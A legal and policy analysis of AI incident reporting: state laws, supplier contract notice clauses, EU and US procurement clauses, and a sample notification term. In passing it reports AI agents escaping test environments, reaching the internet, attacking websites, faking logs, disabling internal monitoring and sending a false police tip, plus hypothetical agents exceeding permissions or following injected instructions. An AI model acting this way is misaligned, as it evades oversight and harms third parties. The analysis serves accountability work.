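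Illinois's independent auditors may help from 2028, since they must assess a company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with its framework. They could find that a promised monitoring system doesn't work, but they couldn't require the company to promise a better one.

The reasonable-belief standard probably doesn't create a duty to look for evidence. It depends on facts and not on what a company chooses to conclude, but the developer must still be "learning" those facts. It is hard to argue that a company has learned what is in a log nobody has opened.

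It is less clear when the clock starts after an automated alert. Suppose monitoring software flags an injury on Friday evening and an engineer reads the alert on Monday. The company could argue that the clock started on Monday, while a regulator could reply that the company built the software to detect incidents and so knew about the injury on Friday. If courts accept the regulator's argument, companies with good monitoring will have the earliest deadlines, and companies with no monitoring will have no deadline at all. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, have agreed to search for incidents.

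### Monitoring, logs and attribution

The fastest way to detect an incident is to watch agents while they work, including during training and evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts events into categories) that looks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Detecting such incidents could take seconds.

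The classifier would probably not have caught the Philadelphia tip. The model was supposed to be online, it wasn't trying to escape, and it broke none of the instructions that Anthropic listed. A monitor would have needed to recognise that a form on a real police website was the wrong place for an invented example. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that Anthropic later decided to cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations, a measure aimed at preventing such incidents rather than detecting them.

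Monitoring also has to cover everything the agents do. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

Searching old records is slower, partly because there are so many. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If an automated scan of that size wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000, staff would have about 4,800 false alarms to read, which would take about 800 hours at ten minutes each.

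A company can search only the records it has kept. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost its record of the Medicare intrusion on 19 July, two days before it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. None of the three acts sets a minimum period for keeping agent logs. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and to keep audit reports for five years after they retire a model. A developer there could therefore delete its agent logs long before it may discard its description of how it finds incidents.

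Logs of customers' conversations contain private information, and keeping them for a long time creates a large store that thieves may target. Records from internal tests usually raise fewer privacy concerns, and the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents both came from internal work. A rule could require developers to keep internal test records for a year or two without covering customer data.

Outsiders can detect incidents, but they often can't tell whose agent was responsible. Claude left the name and contact fields blank on the Philadelphia form, and the police department objected that the system had presented made-up information "as though it came from a person". An officer who doubted the tip would have had no reason to call Anthropic. The research laboratory Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's, according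 to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. An attribution that uncertain may not give a developer a reasonable belief that its own model was involved, so a vague complaint might not start the clock.

Developers could make this easier by attaching an identifier to every request their agents send to other computers. Identifiers helped in the German wiki incident, where researchers could count the agents because they announced themselves as OpenAI systems. An agent that writes its own identifier can leave it out, so the developer's network software should add it, with a digital signature to stop impostors from copying it. Some websites would then block agents that carry identifiers, which would make tests on the live internet harder to run. To avoid this, a developer could instead keep a private record of each agent's outgoing requests. When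 a victim supplied the time and source address of an attack, the developer could check the record the same day.

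## What AI suppliers' contracts promise to tell customers

Under all three state laws, developers report incidents to government. None requires a developer to tell the businesses that use its models, and a business cannot request a copy of the report from the state. If a model escapes its developer's controls, a bank whose agents run on that model will learn of it from the developer's public statements, the press or a notice under its contract.

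In their published standard terms for business customers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all promise to notify a customer when a security breach affects its data. Their notice clauses don't cover a model that misbehaves without affecting customer data. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, which are mostly private, so some banks and governments may have stronger promises.

### Data breaches, security incidents and model behaviour

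Suppose a hospital uses an AI service to manage its wards. If a thief copies patient records from the supplier's servers, that is a data breach. If an attacker takes the service offline for a day or steals the model's weights without exposing customer data, that is a security incident but not a data breach. If the model cancels 40 operations after staff told it only to suggest changes, that is a model-behaviour incident, which may involve no attacker or security failure.

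One event can involve AI misbehavior, a security compromise and a data leak, as when an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions in an email and sends patient records to a stranger.

Suppliers use these terms loosely. Microsoft promises notice of "security incidents", but its incident management page describes the trigger as a breach involving unauthorised loss, disclosure or modification of customer data, which is a data breach. OpenAI distinguishes security incidents from data breaches more clearly. The security measures attached to its business agreement (OpenAI, 2024) describe a response plan for events that compromise the confidentiality, availability or integrity of its services, but OpenAI promises to notify customers only of a personal data breach. If an attack corrupted the service but exposed no personal data, the response plan would therefore apply, but OpenAI would not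 be obliged to tell anyone who relied on the service.

### What triggers a notice

The notice clauses are similar because they follow the same law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR calls a company that decides why and how to use personal data a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf a processor. Article 33 requires a processor to notify the controller of a personal data breach without undue delay. AI suppliers are usually processors, and their contracts repeat the GDPR's definition of a breach almost word for word.

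The four suppliers make their promises in addenda on data processing or data protection. OpenAI (2025) took effect in January 2026. The others are Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* and Microsoft's data protection addendum. *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (PPC Land, 2026) describes the May 2026 edition of Microsoft's addendum.

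| Supplier | Event that triggers notice | Deadline | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breach of security affecting a customer's personal data | Without undue delay | Personal data only |
| Anthropic | Breach of Anthropic's security affecting a customer's personal data | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours | Personal data only |
| Google | Breach of Google's security affecting any customer data | Promptly and without undue delay | Only data on systems that Google controls |
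| Microsoft | Breach of security affecting customer data | 72 hours | Some services excluded |

Google's promise covers more kinds of data than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. If thieves copied a chemical company's secret formula from Google's servers, Google would have to tell the company. The other two addenda would require notice only if the file also contained personal data. Most business documents contain a name or email address, so the difference will rarely decide whether a customer hears about a theft.

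The deadlines are hard to compare because they start from different events. Anthropic's 48 hours run from when it becomes aware of the breach, while Microsoft's 72 hours run from when it officially declares an incident, according to the Microsoft page. If engineers at each company recognised a breach on Monday morning and managers formally declared it on Thursday morning, Anthropic's notice would be due on Wednesday and Microsoft's on Sunday. According to its GDPR guidance, Microsoft can also delay a notice if it believes that sending one would increase the risk to other customers. This is sensible when a notice might alert an attacker who is still inside other customers' systems, but the customer awaiting notice cannot check Microsoft's judgement.

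OpenAI's and Google's contracts set no deadline in hours for notifying customers. A customer could argue that a week was undue delay, and the supplier could reply that it needed the week to find out whose data was affected. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the 29 days between recording the Medicare intrusion and telling the Australian government.

Contracts also differ on when a notice counts as given. Microsoft can deliver notices by email, through an online portal or on a website, and under the April 2025 edition of its terms, a notice is given on the date Microsoft makes it available (Microsoft, 2025). A warning posted to a portal on Friday evening would count as given that day, even if the customer first opened it on Tuesday. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, by contrast, a formal notice takes effect only when the other party receives it.

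Google's notice to a customer must describe the nature of the incident, the customer resources affected, Google's response and the steps it recommends the customer take. Google can send what it knows first and the rest later. Both Google and Anthropic state in their contracts that a notice is not an admission of fault, which gives a supplier's lawyers one less reason to hold it back.

Each supplier's promise also excludes some services or data. Microsoft covers only data in environments that it or its subcontractors control, so a 2024 copy of its *Privacy & Security Terms* excludes Azure AI services that run on a customer's own dedicated hardware, along with several search and map products. Microsoft added a product called Web IQ to the exceptions in August 2026 (Microsoft, *Summary of Changes*, 2026).

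### When the model misbehaves and no data leaks

An event normally triggers these clauses only if it involves a security failure, the customer's data, and systems the supplier is responsible for. Incidents caused by a model's behaviour often involve none of the three.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the public accounts do not suggest that OpenAI's agents touched data OpenAI held for its customers. A business running its own agents on the same models would have had good reason to want to know about the escape and the faked logs, but OpenAI's addendum gave it no right to be told. The addendum also would not have required a notice about the agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI, unless they had also exposed personal data.

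Damage to the customer itself may not trigger a notice either. Suppose a retailer connects an agent to its stock database, hosted with Google, and the agent deletes the database after being told to leave it alone. The retailer has lost customer data on systems that Google controls. But the agent used a password the retailer gave it, so there was no breach of Google's security, and Google's clause almost certainly doesn't apply. The retailer would notice the missing database without Google's help, but it would not learn whether the same model had done this to other retailers.

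Prompt injection is a harder case. If an attacker's hidden instructions cause an agent to send out personal data that the customer submitted, the disclosure is clearly unauthorised. But Anthropic's and Google's clauses cover only breaches of "Anthropic's security" and "Google's security", so both could argue that their own security held and that the attacker tricked a tool the customer had chosen to connect to its inbox. OpenAI would find this harder to argue because its definition refers to "a breach of security" without naming whose, but it could still reply that the data leaked from the customer's inbox and not from anything OpenAI was processing. The customer would do better to rely on its own logs than on winning this argument.

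Theft of a model's weights is outside the clauses as well, unless the thieves also took customer data.

Suppliers have been revising their AI terms often, but mostly on subjects other than incident notification. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* for the year to November 2026 lists new rules on responsible use, automated classifiers and agents, but describes none of them as a duty to notify customers of AI incidents. The summary covers Microsoft's product terms. Microsoft (2026) issued a new edition of its separate data protection addendum in November.

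Suppliers have reasons to promise so little. A data breach affects particular customers, whom the supplier can usually identify, while a flaw in a model affects everyone who uses it, to very different degrees. A model that sometimes ignores an instruction to stop is a serious problem for a warehouse that lets it run conveyors, but hardly matters to a firm that uses it to summarise meetings. If a supplier with 100,000 business customers had 80 losses of control in a year and wrote to every customer about each, it would send eight million notices, and customers would soon stop reading them. A supplier may also not want to publicise a weakness before it has a fix.

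These reasons make a better case for selective notice than for no notice. The shared model would also make notice valuable, because a failure in one company's warehouse is evidence about every other warehouse that uses the model. By contrast, customers whose data was untouched in a data breach lose little by not hearing about it.

### Other notices that may hint at an incident

Some clauses could reveal an incident indirectly. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access when its services are at risk or under attack, and must make reasonable efforts to give written notice. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement contained a similar promise, but allowed OpenAI to suspend access first and explain later when necessary. It also required OpenAI to tell customers when an update materially reduced what the service could do, and let them end the contract if that happened. If OpenAI had removed a model's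 ability to browse the web after an escape, it would have had to tell customers about the removal but not the reason for it. A new edition of the agreement took effect in January 2026, according to the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas (2026).

Customers may also learn of an incident through a confidentiality clause. Anthropic treats what customers submit as confidential, and it must promptly tell a customer if the law compels it to disclose that material, unless the law forbids telling them. So if Anthropic had to include a customer's conversation in an incident report to California, the customer should be told. But a developer could usually describe the incident without including anything confidential.

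Microsoft gives one type of notice specifically about AI, which covers changes of subcontractor. It normally gives at least six months' notice before a new subprocessor, meaning a subcontractor that handles customer data, gains access to that data. In May 2026 it cut this to 30 days for subprocessors that support AI functions, and allowed customers to disable the new subprocessor until six months after the notice. According to PPC Land, a customer that wants to refuse one altogether may have to cancel a whole suite of products, including email. The notice is still useful for incidents, because a customer that knows whose model it uses can recognise its supplier when that company announces an escape.

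### What a customer can do about a missing notice

Even when a supplier breaks its promise, the customer can recover little. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and lost data. A software firm that had paid $60,000 in that period and lost $2 million because a breach notice came two weeks late could recover at most $60,000, and possibly nothing if the whole loss was lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 terms had a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

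Both contracts send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Courts will therefore rarely decide when a supplier became "aware" of a breach or how much delay is "undue", and customers will have few published rulings to rely on.

Anthropic also allows a customer to audit its compliance with the data addendum, normally no more than once a year. The customer must pay Anthropic's reasonable costs unless the law requires the audit or the audit is a response to a security breach. The audit right covers how Anthropic protects data, so it would not let a customer investigate why a model ignored an instruction.

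### Laws that require notice between suppliers and customers

A company that cannot negotiate better terms may still be able to rely on legislation, and the EU AI Act goes furthest. Articles 20, 25 and 26 put duties on both providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but the EU postponed that part of the Act, so they will not apply before December 2027.

Article 20 gives deployers the clearest right to be told about a faulty system. A provider that considers its high-risk system to be in breach of the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This duty applies even if no data has leaked and nobody has been hurt. For example, if a company discovered that its software for ranking emergency patients systematically underrated chest pain in women, it would have to tell the hospitals that used it when it took corrective action.

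Article 25 requires a firm that builds a high-risk system on another company's model or components to have a written agreement with that supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply with the Act. The article does not mention incident notices, but the firm must report serious incidents, and to do that it may need to know that the underlying model has started to behave differently. The firm could therefore reasonably insist on incident notices, and the supplier could reply that ordinary technical documentation is enough. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

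Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider immediately when they identify a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. Even if no harm has occurred, a deployer must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

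All three articles apply only to high-risk systems. They would not help a law firm whose AI research assistant invents cases, or a shop whose customer-service agent gives unauthorised refunds.

European banks, insurers and other financial firms have been subject to a separate set of rules, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), since January 2025. Article 30 lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Every contract must oblige the supplier to help when an incident related to its service occurs, either free or at a price fixed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also state what the supplier has to report, including any development that might materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels.

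A hosted AI model is very probably a technology service under DORA, but the Act defines incidents by their effect on the security of computer systems. A payments agent that got around an access control would fit that definition much better than one that used its normal permissions to pay the wrong people. The clause on service levels is also of limited help, because service levels usually measure availability and response time, and a model can meet both targets while failing to follow its instructions.

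In New York, banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the Department of Financial Services must follow the state's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500. Section 500.11 requires them to have policies for outside suppliers that cover, where applicable, contract terms under which the supplier notifies the firm of a cybersecurity event that directly affects the firm's systems or the private information the supplier holds for it. The duty falls on the financial firm, which has to persuade its supplier to accept those terms.

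New York's definition of a cybersecurity event is unusually broad. It includes unsuccessful attempts, and it covers misuse and disruption as well as unauthorised access. If a supplier's agent tried and failed to break into a bank's network, that would be a cybersecurity event, though the supplier might deny that the attempt "directly" affected the bank. A bank that wanted notice of model misbehaviour could argue that an agent misused the bank's systems by exceeding its instructions. An ordinary wrong answer would be much harder to fit within the definition.

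Section 500.17 requires the firm to notify the department within 72 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident has occurred, including one at a supplier. The state's new AI office is in the same department, so from January 2027 the department could receive reports of the same event from both the developer and the bank, and could ask questions if only the bank reported it.

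The US federal government is a large customer, and it can require by contract what its voluntary guidance only requests. A long-standing Defense Department clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report cyber incidents that affect protected defence information, or the systems that hold it, within 72 hours of discovery. The clause covers compromised networks and information, so it would not require a contractor to report that its model gave an analyst false figures.

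### A notice that passes through several companies

A hospital often has no contract with the company that trained the model. It buys a drafting tool from a software firm, which buys access to the model from a developer or a cloud company. Google addresses this by requiring customers that are processors to forward its incident notices promptly to the controller.

Each company in the chain has its own notification deadline, which starts when it learns of the breach. Suppose a breach at Anthropic exposes patients' data, and the software firm has promised to tell the hospital within 72 hours. If Anthropic takes its full 48 hours to tell the firm and the firm takes its full 72, the hospital then has another 72 hours under the GDPR to notify its data regulator. The regulator could hear about the breach eight days after Anthropic did, even if everyone meets their deadline.

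The supplier would not have promised to tell the software firm about model-behaviour incidents, so it might never do so. Even if the software firm had promised to notify the hospital of every AI incident, it could report only those it knew about.

### What customers must tell suppliers

Developers also need information from their customers. A developer may have a record of the commands its model produced, but it cannot tell from that record that a conveyor moved and broke somebody's wrist. If the customer does not mention the injury, the developer may never learn enough to have a duty to report it.

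The standard contracts require customers to report very little. Anthropic requires a customer to notify it promptly if the customer believes its account has been compromised or is under an attack that could harm the service. OpenAI's May 2025 terms required prompt notice of unauthorised access to the account or the services. Google asks for notice of unauthorised use or access, in terms published by a reseller that supplies US government agencies. These clauses protect the supplier's systems from intruders. If a warehouse's AI agent kept running after an order to stop, none of them would require the warehouse to tell the supplier, because the account was secure and its use was authorised.

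Anthropic's customers must cooperate with its reasonable requests for information that support compliance with its usage policy, but Anthropic would have to suspect that something was wrong before asking. Customers can also volunteer feedback.

Other terms give customers a reason not to report harm to the supplier. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement required customers to defend OpenAI against outside claims related to the applications they had built. A software firm that told OpenAI its product had injured a patient would be supplying evidence for a claim the firm might have to pay. Anthropic requires a similar defence against claims over what customers submit or their breaches of its policies, and makes customers responsible for checking whether the model's output suits their purpose. A cautious lawyer might well advise the customer to fix the problem without reporting it.

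Suppliers could search their customers' records instead, but contracts and privacy law restrict this. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI could use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. A duty to report incidents might justify examining one customer's records after a complaint, but it would be a weaker reason to read every customer's records in case something had gone wrong.

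Anthropic also deletes a customer's data within 30 days of the end of a contract, unless it needs the data for legal reasons, to deal with a dispute or to combat harmful use. If a customer closes its account on 1 June after an agent injures someone, and the injured person's lawyer writes to Anthropic on 15 July, Anthropic may no longer have any record of what the agent did. If the customer had reported the injury in May, Anthropic could have kept the logs under one of those exceptions, and it would have known the facts that trigger the reporting deadline.

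## How to write a notification term for AI incidents

Suppliers' standard contracts provide for notice of data breaches and little else, but a customer with enough bargaining power can write its own notification term. Governments have published the most complete examples. EU public bodies can use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that does not represent the Commission's official position. Australian agencies have the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for federal agencies, put a clause on large language models into effect on 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the clause's deadlines, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy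 for new contracts* (2026) describes its remedies.

| | EU model clauses | Australian template | US GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system does not conform to the clauses | A known or suspected AI incident or hazard; optional extras, such as wrong outputs | An incident that may affect government data; a change that degrades the model; a material violation of the clause |
| Deadline | No fixed time | Immediately | 72 hours for incidents and violations; seven days for degradation |
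| Follow-up | New versions of the risk documents | A plan to fix the problem within five days, if the buyer asks | Daily updates until the incident is over |
| Logs | Retention until the contract ends, then transfer to the customer | Logging capability; optional clause on retaining documents | Retention for 90 days |
| Main remedies | Audit, then default if defects remain | No payment while a security incident prevents use; termination | Suspension at any time; limited decommissioning costs |

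The EU clauses have the weakest notice requirement. A supplier that has reason to think its system breaches them must correct it immediately and inform the customer "accordingly", but the clauses set no deadline for informing the customer. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells criticised the 2025 update as minor and found that the official commentary gives little guidance on applying the clauses.

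### Which events count

Morgan Lewis (2014), in advice on security contracts, contrasted a definition that covers only actual breaches with one that also covers broken security protocols and new threats. The parties to an AI contract must similarly decide whether a model has to cause damage to trigger notification, or whether violating a limit is enough.

A broad definition can require an absurd number of notices. One optional trigger in the Australian template is a system "producing incorrect or harmful AI Outputs". If a system answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, the seller would have to send the buyer 100 immediate notices a day. A better term would define a drop in reliability as a rise in the error rate.

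GSA had to narrow its June 2026 draft, which covered any incident affecting any contractor that handled government data. The final clause covers only incidents that affect a model used in the contract and may compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). This removes many irrelevant notices, but it probably excludes incidents in which an agent causes damage elsewhere, such as by breaking into another company's website.

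Severity tiers let a term cover many kinds of event without treating them all as emergencies. The Australian incident clause has only one tier and requires the seller to stop the system immediately on learning of any incident or hazard. Under a literal reading, a hospital could lose its scheduling software because of a hazard that had not yet harmed anyone. A tiered term could reserve automatic shutdown for the most serious events.

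### When the clock starts and how long it runs

Under GSA's clause, the 72-hour notice period for a security incident starts at discovery, but the 72-hour period for a violation of the clause starts only when the contractor has "actual knowledge" of it. The Australian template requires notice as soon as the seller "is aware or suspects". Under EU data-protection law, the EDPB, the board of European data regulators, considers a company aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty.

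A strict standard gives people a reason to avoid knowing about incidents. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, complained that staff at some companies deliberately delayed telling senior managers about breaches, mistakenly believing this postponed the 72-hour deadline. That is one person's observation, but a contract can easily remove the incentive by treating what any employee or contractor knows as known to the vendor.

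A contract can also settle what happens when an automated alert goes unread over a weekend. The parties could agree to treat the supplier as knowing about an event 24 hours after the alert, whether or not anyone has read it. The supplier then has time to dismiss false alarms but gains nothing by ignoring the alert. The customer should ask for monitoring as a separate promise.

The deadline should depend on what the customer can do with the news. A day's delay matters a great deal if an agent is still sending payments, but a week is tolerable if a model has become slightly worse at reading invoices. A 24-hour deadline is easier to enforce than "immediately", which sounds stricter but lets the parties argue about what it means.

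### Notices, logs and cooperation

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of its clause, required a notice to cover five matters, as far as the contractor knew them:

- the nature and scope of the incident;
- the data it might have affected;
- the immediate steps the contractor had taken;
- the expected time to resolve it;
- measures to prevent a recurrence.

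An AI term should also require the notice to include the model version, the date the supplier detected the event, and what the customer should do now. Customers running an older version can then ignore the notice, and everyone can see how long detection took.

The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, divides the work into preparation, detection, containment, recovery and a review afterwards. A first notice mainly helps with containment, so it can be short and incomplete, while an account of the cause belongs in the review. According to Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB’s Final Guidelines*, European guidance on data breaches also allows a company to supply details in phases, so it should not wait for a full risk assessment before notifying.

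The customer and the supplier both need the logs to find the cause of an incident. GSA's first draft required contractors to preserve them for 90 days, counted from the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a 90-day period would have left 18 days to investigate. Counting from the first notice would avoid this, as long as the supplier had not already deleted the logs. The EU clauses address that risk by requiring suppliers to keep the logs they control for the length of the contract.

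A requirement that the vendor retain logs does not guarantee that the agency can see them. Mondaq notes that GSA's final clause excludes logs from the outputs that the government owns, so an agency can't demand them as its own property. The clause does require the system to provide a summary of an agent's recorded steps, but not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A cooperation term should also set a deadline for the vendor to hand over logs and make available an engineer who can explain them.

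### Confidentiality and regulators

Suppliers will want to keep notices confidential, so the customer needs an exception for regulators. The common exception for disclosures "required by law" would not let a hospital send a supplier's notice to Cal OES, because California's law lets members of the public report incidents but does not require deployers to do so.

The Australian template has a broader exception. The buyer can share the seller's confidential information when the law requires or authorises disclosure, and can also give it to ministers, parliament and other federal agencies. The list does not expressly mention people harmed by the incident, so a customer that wants to warn them should add them.

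### Subcontractors and remedies

Legal 500 notes that a contractor that builds on another company's model may depend on that company for information about incidents and changes. The usual solution is a flow-down clause, which obliges the contractor to put the same duties in its own contracts. National Law Review advises customers to settle who is responsible if the model developer's terms conflict with theirs.

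GSA's June draft would have imposed duties on companies throughout the supply chain, including some that had never thought of themselves as government contractors, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA's final clause imposes flow-down duties only on subcontractors that handle government data.

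That principle works for data breaches but not for failures in the model itself. A developer that finds its model sometimes ignores orders to stop has the important information, even if it has never seen a customer's data. A term for AI incidents should therefore cover the company that trained the model as well as those that process the data. This will often be impossible with an open-weight model because the customer may have no contract with the developer beyond a public licence.

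Damages are a poor remedy for a late notice because the customer has to prove what it would have done with an earlier one. The parties could agree on a fixed sum for each day of delay, such as $5,000, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a penalty. Under GSA's clause, if the government ends the contract for cause, the contractor may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, that is at most $100,000, and it covers removing the system rather than the harm from a late warning.

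The right to stop using the system is more useful. GSA can suspend a model at any time. The Australian buyer does not have to pay for a period in which a security incident prevents it from using the service, and it can demand a plan that identifies the root cause. But the payment rule covers only security incidents, so it may not apply when the buyer switches off a system because the model is misbehaving.

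### A sample term

The term below combines these parts. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to the contract and local law.

1. The Supplier must notify the Customer's named incident contact within:
   - **24 hours (Tier 1)** if Customer data may have reached an unauthorised person, if an agent working for the Customer acted outside its written permissions for more than an hour, or if the service puts anyone at risk of injury;
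   - **72 hours (Tier 2)** if an agent acted outside its written permissions in any other case, including in the Supplier's tests or at another customer, and the Customer uses the same model with similar permissions;
   - **seven days (Tier 3)** if the model's error rate on the Agreed Tests rises by more than a quarter, or if the Supplier weakens a safeguard.
2. Time runs from when any employee or contractor of the Supplier has reason to suspect the event, or from 24 hours after an automated alert, whichever is earlier.
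3. The first notice must give the known facts, the dates on which the event began and the Supplier detected it, the model version, and the steps the Customer should take. The Supplier must send updates daily for Tier 1 and weekly for other tiers until it has resolved the event, and must explain the cause in writing within 30 days.
4. The Supplier must preserve the relevant logs for a year after the first notice. It must provide the logs of the Customer's own use, and an engineer who can explain them, within 48 hours of a request.
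5. Either party may share a notice or log with a regulator, the police, or a person whom the event has harmed or endangered, after removing other customers' data. A notice is not an admission of fault.
6. The Supplier must obtain the same promises from every company that supplies or runs the model, including a promise to notify the Customer directly.
7. If the Supplier misses a deadline, the Customer may suspend the service without charge until the notice arrives. After a second missed deadline in a year, the Customer may end the contract.
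8. The Customer must tell the Supplier within 72 hours of learning that the service has injured anyone.

The last paragraph is there because a developer may have no other way to learn of an injury it must report to the state.

### The sample term applied to three events

Suppose an insurer uses an AI service that reads claims and prepares payments, which a member of staff must approve.

Suppose one of the supplier's engineers sees at 9 am on Monday that a stranger has downloaded 3,000 claim files. This data leak is a Tier 1 event, so the notice is due by 9 am on Tuesday. The insurer would also have heard about the leak under most suppliers' standard terms, though perhaps a day or two later. The larger gains from this term are the fixed deadline for the logs and the right to share them with a regulator.

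**An agent acting beyond its permissions.** At 2 pm on Wednesday, the agent finds a stored password and uses it to send 14 payments without approval. An engineer reads the alert at 3.30 pm and stops the agent at 3.50 pm. Because the agent acted outside its permissions for more than an hour, the insurer must be notified by 3.30 pm on Thursday. Standard data-breach terms would probably not require notice.

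Under Tier 2, the supplier must notify other insurers whose agents have similar permissions by 3.30 pm on Saturday. This notice may be the most valuable because those insurers can remove stored passwords before their own agents find them. The word "written" matters because, without it, the supplier could argue that the payment system permitted the payments by accepting the password.

For example, an update might raise the share of claims that the model misreads from 2% to 2.6% without causing a crash or enough errors for any one customer to notice. That is a 30% rise in the error rate, above the 25% threshold, so the supplier must give notice within seven days of having reason to suspect it. GSA's clause sets the same deadline for a material change that degrades performance.

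The test has to be large enough to distinguish the update's effect from chance. On 1,000 sample claims, the model would make about 20 errors before the update and 26 after it. But an unchanged model would make 26 or more errors about one time in ten, so weekly tests would produce five or six false notices a year. On 20,000 sample claims, an unchanged model would make about 400 errors and almost never reach the threshold of 500. The updated model would make about 520 and trigger the notice.

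The customer should be able to run the tests too, since a supplier that doesn't measure reliability may not suspect that it has dropped. GSA's clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness and safety.

If the model were triaging emergency patients, the same drop could put someone at risk of injury and would belong in Tier 1. Tiers should depend on how the customer uses the model, so a customer with a dangerous use has to tell the supplier about it before signing.

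### How deadlines add up along a supply chain

A hospital buys a drafting tool from a software firm, which gets its model through a cloud company, which gets it from a developer. Each supplier has 72 hours from learning of an event to tell its customer. If the developer learns of a leak of patient records on 1 June, the cloud company may not hear until 4 June, the software firm until 7 June and the hospital until 10 June, nine days after the developer, even though every supplier met its deadline.

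If the hospital then uses its own 72 hours under the GDPR, the data regulator may not hear until 13 June. The table compares other arrangements, assuming that every company uses all the time it is allowed.

| Arrangement | Hospital hears after | Regulator hears after |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours for each supplier | 9 days | 12 days |
| 24 hours for each supplier | 3 days | 6 days |
| Developer notifies the hospital directly within 72 hours | 3 days | 6 days |
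| Developer notifies the hospital directly within 24 hours | 1 day | 4 days |
| 24 hours for each supplier, after four days to confirm the event | 15 days | 18 days |

As the last row shows, a short deadline with a strict knowledge standard can be worse than a longer one that starts on suspicion. If each supplier takes four days to confirm the event before its 24 hours begin, the hospital is notified six days later than it would be under 72-hour limits that start immediately.

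In this example, a 24-hour limit at each of the three steps allows the same total time as a 72-hour limit on direct notice, but direct notice is more robust. Adding two suppliers would add two days to the chain's limit and would not affect direct notice. A chain also fails if one company forgets to forward the notice. If each company forwards 95% of notices, only about 86% get through all three steps.

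The hospital usually does not break the law if the software firm tells it late, because its own 72 hours start when it becomes aware of the breach. It has a harder problem if it discovers the breach itself. Suppose patients start receiving fraudulent calls that quote their medical records, and by 9 am on 3 June the hospital is reasonably certain of a breach. Its report is due on 6 June, four days before the software firm has to tell it anything, so it would have to file an incomplete report and add details later. A right to its own logs within 48 hours would help the hospital much more than another notice.

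Direct notice may be impractical because the developer may not know the hospital exists, and the software firm may prefer not to reveal its customer list. The developer could publish warnings about model flaws on a feed that any user of the model can subscribe to. A feed is unsuitable for reporting a leak of one hospital's records, so the hospital would have to register a contact with the developer or rely on notice passed along the chain.

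### What a contract cannot do

Most customers cannot negotiate these terms. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) offers lawyers sample language that favours the customer, but says that those who cannot negotiate may need to consider how much risk they can tolerate. A dental practice that clicks "I agree", for example, gets the supplier's terms. The US government, by contrast, can insist that its clause overrides the supplier's click-through terms, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains.

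Smaller customers may benefit if suppliers find it easier to offer everyone the terms that governments demand. In *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) expect other buyers to adopt at least parts of the Australian clauses. They call the clauses quite buyer-friendly and expect sellers to ask for changes.

Suppliers worry that a notice will become evidence against them. Stating that a notice is not an admission of fault helps only a little, because the notice still shows what the supplier knew and when. A term that sets minimum contents for the notice and gives the customer access to logs limits how much a cautious supplier can leave out.

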